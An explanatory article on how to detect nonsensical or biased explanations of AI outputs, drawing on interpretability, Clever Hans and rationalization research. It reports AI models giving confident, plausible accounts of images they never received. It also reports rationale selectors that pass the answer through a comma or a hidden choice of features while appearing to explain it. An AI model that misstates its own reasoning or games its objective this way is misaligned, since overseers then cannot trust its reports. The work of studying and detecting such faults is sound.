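# Unsupervised Explanations That Are Nonsensical or Biased, and How to Detect Them

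## What makes an explanation plausible, faithful or unsupervised

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account of what led the system to produce it. Engineers use explanations to find errors in a system, and doctors or judges may use them to decide how much to rely on a prediction. An explanation can read well and still misstate what led to the output. This risk is greatest when the method that produced the explanation had no correct explanations to learn from. Researchers study how to detect false explanations when there are no correct ones to compare them with.

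*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small text-only language model trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, the model scored higher than every leading image-reading system in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could rely only on cues in the wording of the questions and regularities in how the benchmark was built. It still gave the kind of reasons a radiologist would give, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own reference explanations.

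Systems that do receive images can behave similarly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical image-and-text models, 38 to 43% of responses made claims about the image even though the model gave the same answer whatever the image contained. How much the images matter depends largely on the questions. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) compared six models with and without images, and scores fell sharply on medical questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but stayed relatively stable on those from *JAMA*.

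### Five kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. One way to get these numbers is to mask one word at a time and record how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses a fact-checking example in which the claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, and the evidence mentions Los Angeles County. An attribution might give the highest numbers to "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

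A rationale is a part of the input, such as a few words, that a method selects as the basis of the prediction. For the same claim, it might consist of the phrases "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

In a self-explanation, a language model gives reasons for its own answer. It may write them after the answer, or it may first write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought. For the riots, it might state that they took place in Los Angeles County, that this is the country's most populous county, and that the claim is therefore true.

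Labels for internal features and descriptions of activations both describe the inside of the network. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of stages called layers. Each layer computes new lists from those of the layer before. The text-only X-ray model has 36 layers. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes while the network processes an input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, because both carry information that an observer cannot easily decode.

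A single number in an activation rarely has one meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model represents more features than an activation has numbers, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that splits an activation into a few active features from a large learned set. This set can contain millions of features, too many for people to interpret by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a system in which language models write a label for each feature and score the label. EleutherAI, a research group, illustrates how labels can go wrong with a feature that becomes active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers many sentences in which the feature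 is inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

A description of an activation puts the whole list of numbers into prose without first splitting it into features. The main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

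### Plausible and faithful

The terms for judging all five kinds come from natural language processing (NLP). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Neither property implies the other, so four combinations are possible.

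Suppose a model reports a broken rib because of a dark line across the bone, and its explanation points to that line. The explanation is plausible because a radiologist would accept it, and faithful because the line is what led the model to report the break. The text-only X-ray model gave explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst of all. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

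A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If the X-ray model had written that it chose option C because options with that wording are usually correct in this benchmark, no radiologist would have accepted this as a medical reason. It would still have been the more useful explanation, because it would have exposed the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are neither plausible nor faithful. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. A highlighted comma doesn't convince users and has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Yet people would make better decisions with this system than without it, because they could recognize wrong answers by the odd highlights. Improving users' decisions therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

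Plausibility and faithfulness don't depend on whether the model's answer is correct. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility without regard to correctness, and an explanation can faithfully describe the mistaken process that led a model to a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and will therefore diverge from it for some inputs. They expect that critics will always be able to find a counterexample to any method, so they ask for measures of whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs.

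### Unsupervised explanations and their two faults

An unsupervised explanation comes from a method that never received correct explanations as examples. A developer can instead supervise a text generator by training it on explanations that people wrote, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that this favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. To explain activations, researchers can train a model to answer questions about them whose answers are already known from the surrounding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this training covers only cases where someone can obtain the ground truth, so the method has to generalise to the rest.

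Unsupervised methods avoid this restriction by training on something other than correct explanations. An NLA, for instance, trains on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the method appeals to people who oversee AI systems because it needs no labels or human in the loop and gives every explanation a number. But the training target may not require a true explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the NLA's objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Self-explanations have a similar problem, because a language model's training text contains many explanations by people but hardly any that someone has verified as an account of the model's own computation.

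Two faults can result. The first is nonsense, meaning text that bears no relation to the model's state. Nonsense is sometimes easy to recognise, as in the explanations Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got from a verbalizer without preparatory training. In some of their early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction score rose. This is a borderline case because the reconstructor could evidently still use text that meant nothing to a person. Nonsense can also be a well-formed sentence about something unrelated to the activation, which a reader cannot recognise as nonsense from the sentence alone.

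An explanation can also be biased, meaning that it reflects the explainer's expectations or hides a factor that the model used. For example, a hiring model might favour men while its explanation lists only the applicants' qualifications. Training can introduce these expectations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their verbalizer on Claude Opus 4.5's speculative summaries of what a language model would be attending to in a passage, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. An explanation can also rest entirely on expectations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks the descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could infer from the original input.

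Bias can be measured in a model's diagnoses of medical images. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose images they had not attached, 200 times for each of five types of image. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diseases together were far more common and included emergencies such as a heart attack. Because there was no image, this bias toward disease can only have come from the model and the prompt.

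Biased explanations are usually harder to detect than nonsensical ones. They reflect what the explainer expects, which is often correct, so they can be accurate in most ordinary cases and wrong only when the model does something unexpected, which is when an auditor most needs an accurate explanation.

### Why ground truth is missing

Researchers with access to a network can record every number it computes, but they cannot observe which of those numbers amount to a reason that a person would recognise. Sun therefore treats tests of faithfulness as proxies, each with its own assumptions. Anthropic likewise says that nobody can directly check a description of an activation, because nobody knows what thoughts the activation encodes.

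Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They add that, for similar reasons, nobody can supply faithful explanations as training examples.

Many studies instead compare a model's explanation with reasons that people wrote for the same answer. Close agreement is a sign of plausibility because it shows that the explanation resembles human reasoning, but the model may have reached its answer another way. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that a single human reference measures even plausibility well. In hate-speech detection, for example, annotators with different backgrounds and values can give different labels and reasons for the same text. Sun's comparison of highlighting methods gives some evidence that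 plausibility and faithfulness diverge in practice. Explanations that linked pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but they showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and comprehensiveness, which measures how far the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to explanations that have no basis. They asked 80 people to judge whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, given the artist, country, lyrics and 20 seconds of music. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, whose accuracy the researchers had fixed at 50%, and could change their answers. Half also received an explanation of each prediction. To produce these explanations, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT write a justification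 as though that line had influenced the prediction most.

The explanations did not make people more likely to follow the AI. Participants in both groups switched to its suggestion in only 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Ten people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven who had explanations. However, the group with explanations scored higher on a trust questionnaire, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 23 people who commented on the plausibility of the explanations, only two called them implausible and three were unsure. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, although the AI had only the artist's name, country and lyrics, and no participant remarked on this.

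The experiment is weak evidence about trust because only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in willingness to switch, and they included no genuine explanations for comparison. It is better evidence that readers can find an explanation reasonable when its supposed basis is a random line of a song, and therefore that a reader's approval does little to show that an explanation is faithful.

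### Four substitutes for ground truth

Researchers test explanations in four ways. They can plant a known cause, such as a hint in the prompt, and check whether the explanation mentions it when that cause changes the answer. They can run a null control, which applies the explanation method to something with nothing to explain, such as an untrained network, to see whether the results look just as good. They can change something, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation marks as decisive, and check whether the output changes accordingly. Finally, they can test simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read the explanation can predict the model's behaviour on other inputs.

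Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of the time 200 questions about images without attaching the images, which is close to a null control. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer.

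In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) shows how changing a model's inputs can recover part of the missing ground truth. The study used complete records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and a model that predicts who will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Kamalov hid the results of costly tests in every combination, collected the explanations, and restored the results to see what difference they made. Depending on how the system filled the gaps, 12 to 23% of the total attribution went to tests whose results the model had never received. Language models then turned the attributions into reports for clinicians. Their statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were right only 27 to 41% of the time, until Kamalov added a step that checked each claim against the model.

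Tests that delete words one after another assume that each part of the input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it does not hold for large language models, which may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been deleted. Deletion can also leave unnatural text that the model refuses to answer, and removing even a comma can change an answer. Since the same prompt may produce different answers on different runs, an experimenter needs repeated runs to tell whether the deletion or chance changed the answer.

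## Image models that rely on watermarks, tags and noise

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts how Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to cues in the questioner's posture, and so failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

An image model shows the Clever Hans effect when it gets right answers by relying on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Many spurious features, such as watermarks, are artefacts of how people made or collected the images. Researchers can remove an artefact from an image or add one, and see whether the model's answer changes. This gives them a partial ground truth for judging explanations.

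### A horse classifier that relied on a watermark

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older statistical technique. Both recognised horses with high accuracy.

To find out what each classifier relied on, they used a feature attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and passes that score back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that fed into it, according to how much each contributed. Every pixel p ends up with a relevance R_p, and the relevances add up to the original score f(x):

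Σ R_p = f(x)

A heatmap then shows the most relevant pixels. The neural network's were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag showing their source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier became much less confident that the picture showed a horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

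The neural network also had a fault, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the image. The padding was there only to make the pictures square, but for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not notice this when they inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. They found it later with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a large number of heatmaps into groups of similar ones.

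### Artefacts in models trained without labels

The horse classifiers learned from labelled photographs. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the same effect in models that learn without task labels in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. "Unsupervised" here describes the models, although the heatmaps are unsupervised explanations too.

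Most of these models turn an image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), called a representation. Two images count as similar if the dot product of their representations is large, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To explain a similarity score, Kauffmann and colleagues used an extension of LRP called BiLRP:

BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

For each entry k of the representation, the method computes a relevance map for each of the two images and multiplies every value in one map by every value in the other (⊗). It then adds up the products over all entries to get a number for each pair of regions. These numbers can show, for example, that two images count as similar mainly because of their lower left corners.

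In the medical case, Kauffmann and colleagues tested PubMedCLIP, a version of OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. To imitate the start of the pandemic, when COVID-19 X-rays were scarce, they combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed it. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's representations reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub patients who didn't have it. The test set contained only 25 such X-rays, so this figure rests on about ten errors. Using BiLRP, Kauffmann and colleagues found that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both images had text-like annotations. They could see this without knowing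 which collection an image came from.

Some general-purpose models have related faults. CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. In photographs of fish, CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

The industrial case concerns anomaly detection, in which a model sees only flawless products during training and must then recognise defective ones. A simple detector called D2Neighbors scores a new image x by its distance to the most similar training images u_j:

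f(x) = softmin_j ‖x − u_j‖²

Here softmin is a smoothed version of the minimum. Heatmaps placed most of the relevance on the defects, but some on the background for no apparent reason. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore added a "virtual layer", which converts the image into wave patterns from coarse to fine and back. This leaves the prediction unchanged but allows LRP to assign relevance to each pattern. The unexplained relevance came mostly from the finest patterns, which contained pixel-level noise.

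Kauffmann and colleagues measured the harm by changing the images so that the artefact was no longer a useful guide. The F1 scores in the table combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of defects found. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and task | Change in the test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP, COVID-19 | GitHub X-rays only | 88.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP, types of truck | A logo on every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
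| SimCLR, types of fish | Only images with people, classes balanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins, types of fish | Only images with people, classes balanced | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised model, types of fish | Only images with people, classes balanced | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| D2Neighbors, product defects | Smoother method of resizing | F1 0.92 | F1 0.80 |
| PatchCore, product defects | Smoother method of resizing | F1 0.92 | F1 0.85 |

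Surprisingly, D2Neighbors became worse at detecting defects when a new resizing method improved the images. The method removed fine noise that the detector partly relied on, so all anomaly scores fell and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

### Why the learning method matters

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults less to the data than to how the models learn. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and writing or faces in an image often help with that. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture is enough for that. This is why, on the same images of garbage trucks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the truck rather than the logo, unlike CLIP.

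This comparison isn't conclusive, because CLIP's training data also differed, consisting of captioned images from the internet. Kauffmann and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with the anomaly detector D2Neighbors, keeping the training images the same and changing only the power to which it raises each pixel difference. With the first power, many tiny differences in the background can add up to a high score, and F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74 after the change in resizing. With the fourth power, a few large differences dominate the score, and F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.83.

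The faults were also partly repairable. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised accuracy on the trucks with added logos from 80.5% to 85.0%. Blurring the input raised D2Neighbors' F1 score under the new resizing from 0.80 to 0.93.

### How one faulty model affects many systems

Developers often train a small classifier on the representations of a foundation model, a large model that someone else has trained. The classifier never receives the image itself, so it cannot recover information that the representation lacks. If the representation holds a lot of information about people and little about fish, even a weak link between people and one species of fish can sway the classifier's answers.

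The fault can pass from one model to another. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, explains in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, and the COVID-19 classifier inherited it from PubMedCLIP. Developers could correct their own classifiers, but they would have to repeat the work for every new task, so Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the foundation model.

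Foundation models for pathology, which analyse images of tissue samples, have a similar problem. Hospitals stain and scan samples differently, and *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models it tested strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Biological features outweighed the signs of the centre in only one model, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, the errors were traceable to images of the other type from the same centre. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended the testing to 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. Choosing a more robust model or correcting its representations afterwards reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but didn't remove it.

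### Experiments with planted artefacts

In these studies, researchers used explanations to find faults that accuracy scores had hidden. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone could use explanations to find an artefact they didn't already suspect. They reached a much less favourable conclusion.

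The researchers trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In each training set, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images in one class. They then added the same artefact to new images that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the model switched its prediction to the class that had the artefact in training. They classed a model as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact. They therefore knew which models relied on an artefact before they examined any explanations.

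Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attributions, from four methods that produce heatmaps.
- Concept scores, which measure how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies through example images, such as "hospital tag".
- Rankings of the training images that most influenced a given prediction.

Heatmaps were compared on a visual similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The detection measure compares a faulty model's heatmap of an image containing the artefact with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the artefact. For bone age, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the tag, but only between 0.13 and 0.21 on the blur. A heatmap can highlight a tag in one spot where a reader can recognise it, but a blur is spread across the background, and someone who sees the background highlighted has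 little reason to suspect blurring.

Another measure applies when the auditor has only images without the artefact. It compares the heatmaps that a faulty model and a sound model produce for the same clean image. If the two are very similar, the heatmap does not reveal the fault. In the bone-age models with the tag, guided backpropagation scored 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their heatmaps differed between the models. But an auditor usually has no sound version of the model to compare, and a heatmap of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown artefact.

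The other explanations depended even more directly on what the auditor already suspected. When the researchers tested for the artefacts as concepts, concept scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but worked poorly for the blur. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, gave no sign of a fault. Training-image rankings helped with all three artefacts, but only if the auditor chose a test image containing the artefact and noticed it in the top-ranked images too.

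Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who didn't know that the model might rely on an artefact, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Training-image rankings also lowered the median rating of a sound model from 4 to 3, so the caution they caused was not specific to faulty models. Among participants who knew about this possibility, only those given concept scores rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

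People may also notice that a model uses an irrelevant feature but not mind. In Müller and Klausing's *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants judged a simulated AI that classified pictures of railway trespassers as dangerous or not. The explanation for each picture was a set of other images that the AI treated as similar. If these all had the same background, the AI was using the background. Participants generally didn't object to this, and some preferred it.

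Explanations are therefore most useful when the artefact is visible and the auditor already suspects it. The auditor also has to examine an image that contains the artefact and ask for an explanation of the class associated with it. Kauffmann and colleagues had no particular artefact in mind, but their X-rays contained annotations, which are obviously not symptoms. Ordinary heatmaps did not show the noise in the product images, and the researchers found it only by adding a layer that separated fine patterns from coarse ones.

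### Information that people cannot see

The differences between heatmaps of clean images could mean that explanations contain evidence that people miss. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by using a classifier instead of a human reader. For each of three planted artefacts, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested how accurately it could identify which of the remaining 60 models were faulty from single explanations. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

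With heatmaps, the classifier scored 0.72 to 0.83 on simple flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it scored at least 0.98 even for images that lacked the artefact and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these heatmaps that a person could have used.

The result shows that information about the fault is present, but it doesn't give an auditor a practical method. The classifier needed 140 models that the researchers already knew to be faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all relied on the same artefact as the models in the test. An auditor with a single model and an unknown artefact has no such examples. The images were also much simpler than X-rays or photographs.

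### Warnings about sound models

Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps could raise false alarms by highlighting a tag that the model did not use. They gave tagged images to models that did not rely on the tag, and compared the resulting heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for a model that did. The similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 for bone-age images and 0.73 to 0.81 for dog breeds.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a controlled version of the horse experiment. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs to make three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. Models trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random dog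 as more dog-like than a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including LRP with the same settings as in the horse study. When a test image had a watermark, pixels in that area received about twice the average importance, whichever training set the model had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the training watermarks were informative accounted for at most 3%. The heatmaps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which serves as a null control because it doesn't use the model.

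The study tested only one type of neural network and used each method's default settings, so other combinations might do better. Still, its results suggest that the heatmap in the original horse example might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it. Removing the tag from horse images and adding it to the Ferrari image gave stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the tag.

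### How often a warning is right

False alarms matter more when few models are faulty. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that 10 out of 100 models rely on an artefact, and that a method flags 80% of these and 30% of the other 90. It will flag 8 faulty models and 27 sound ones. The chance that a flagged model is faulty is then:

8 / (8 + 27) ≈ 23%

An auditor who rejected every flagged model would reject more than three sound models for each faulty one. The absence of a flag would be more informative, since only 2 of the 65 unflagged models, or about 3%, would be faulty. Reducing false alarms would make flags much more reliable. If the method flagged only 10% of the sound models, it would produce 9 false flags, and 47% of all flags would be correct. If half of the 100 models were faulty, the original method would produce 40 correct flags and 15 false ones, so 73% would be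 correct.

A flag is therefore best treated as a reason to test further. The auditor can remove the suspected artefact, or add it to other images, and see whether the model's answers change.

### Newer methods

Several recent methods try to find artefacts that a person checking heatmaps one by one would miss. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful segments and averages the heatmap within each one. Comparing these averages across many images revealed artefacts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them. The method depends on the segmentation isolating the artefact. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of an earlier method, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of their examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

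*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) addresses cases where the artefact is missing from the image being explained. In its test, a classifier of sheep and cows had learned to rely on a planted red patch. An ordinary heatmap of a misclassified sheep could not reveal the patch, because that photograph didn't contain it. The new method finds the training images that most influenced the error, then shows which pixels in them mattered. Those pixels were mostly in the patch.

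Sorting heatmaps into groups has had mixed results since the aeroplane discovery. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting faulty models when data are scarce and nearly every training image follows the misleading pattern. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't. But most of the methods require the images containing the artefact to be identified first, and SpRAy had difficulty doing this when the features were complex or exceptions to the pattern were very rare. The shortage of exceptions also made it hard to tell which correction had worked best.

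The method in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) requires the auditor to name a suspected attribute in advance, such as a demographic characteristic. It compares heatmaps from three models: the one under audit, one that predicts the attribute, and one trained on balanced data. If the audited model and the attribute model share regions that the balanced model doesn't account for, this suggests that the audited model relies on the attribute. Sorting the results for individual images showed that a single dataset can contain several such patterns, which an average over all images would hide.

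*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent to form hypotheses about which attributes affect a classifier, for instance that it favours white dogs, and to test each one with experiments on images. The agent reports a bias only after several experiments have supported it. This method tests the model's behaviour directly instead of relying on heatmaps, but the agent can find only the artefacts it chooses to test.

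## Text excerpts that carry the answer in a comma

Heatmaps explain a classifier after training, and they can highlight a watermark that the classifier never used. One way to avoid this is to build a classifier that can use only its explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola did this for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). Their system picks a short excerpt from a document as the rationale, then bases its prediction on the excerpt alone.

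The excerpt can still be worthless as an explanation. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a system that judged what beer reviews said about aroma. One reviewer complained that "stale cereal grains dominate". The system correctly classified the review as negative but gave a single hyphen as its rationale.

### How a system learns to pick excerpts

The system consists of two networks. The selector receives the whole review X, which has l words, and outputs a mask M with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop. Multiplying the two leaves the rationale Z:

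Z = M ⊙ X

The predictor receives only Z and outputs a probability for each label. Training adjusts both networks together so that the correct label Y gets as high a probability as possible. A penalty keeps the rationale short and connected:

λ₁ |(words kept)/l − s| + λ₂ Σ |M_t − M_{t−1}|

The first term pushes the share of kept words toward a target s, such as 10%. The second counts the switches between kept and dropped words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set each term's strength. The training data contain the correct labels but not the correct rationales, so the rationales are unsupervised explanations.

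This procedure approximately maximises the mutual information between the rationale and the label:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. The data determine H(Y), so the system can only reduce H(Y | Z). The best possible predictor's average error, measured as cross-entropy, equals H(Y | Z), so training for accuracy helps reduce it. The system is therefore trained to select the excerpt that makes the label easiest to guess, whether or not that excerpt means anything.

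### Why a punctuation mark can score perfectly

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a code that exploits this gap. The selector passes on only a full stop when the review is positive and only a comma when it is negative. Most reviews contain both marks, so the selector can nearly always use this code.

If half the reviews are positive, the uncertainty about the label is one bit. The punctuation mark removes all of it:

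I(Y; Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Even the whole review could not tell a reader more about the label than the comma code does, because a choice between two equally likely labels contains only one bit. A meaningful phrase may well tell the reader less. If phrases let a reader guess the label correctly 90% of the time, they would carry only about 0.53 bits, and training would favour the code.

The code works because the selector reads the entire review, so it can classify the review itself and use the punctuation mark to pass on the result. The code is therefore only as accurate as the selector's classification. The rationale is faithful to the predictor, which did rely on the comma, but not to the whole system, because the selector dropped the words that determined the answer.

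A code can also use the position of the selected part. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained an existing method called L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor then identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel cannot show a digit's shape, but the choice among an image's 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. Jethani and colleagues also prove that if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as labels, and each selected feature adds to the penalty, then the best solution is such a code and selects at most one feature.

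The selector can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a model predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the most informative next test. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could give the predictor the heart imaging when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor could then infer the troponin result from which test it received, even though troponin is not in the rationale. In three artificial datasets with a feature of this kind, methods that trained the selector and predictor together included it only 24 to 62% of the time.

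### An experiment with beer reviews

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave the selector an extra input, the label predicted by a classifier that had read the full review. The selector can then easily learn a code, because it only has to pass that label on through its choice of text. They give full stops and commas as an example of such a code, but their measurements concern rationales in general.

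In the main test, reviews described only the beer's appearance, and rationales averaged eight words. Yu and colleagues measured how well one predictor could classify reviews from the rationale alone and how well another could classify them from the remaining words. A predictor given the full review reached 87.1%.

| How the system selected words | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the leftover words |
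|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector with the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Selector with the predicted label and a penalty for informative leftovers | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector with the predicted label produced rationales that were almost as useful to its predictor as the full review, but it left more evidence in the unselected text than random selection did. This suggests that the predictor got the label from a code rather than from the meaning of the selected words. For a review that compared the beer to swamp water, the rationale was ". looks", "no" and "no".

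A second test used reviews that also covered smell and taste. With the predicted label as an extra input, accuracy rose from 82% to 87%. But the share of selected words that came from passages about appearance, according to human annotators, fell from 86% to 68%.

The original selector may also have learned to encode the label in its choice of excerpt. In a version of the task with more positive than negative reviews, it often chose colour words such as "dark-brown/black color". Yu and colleagues suspect that some colours signalled a positive label and others a negative one. The evidence is weaker here, because a beer's colour can be a real reason for liking its appearance.

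### Bad rationales without a code

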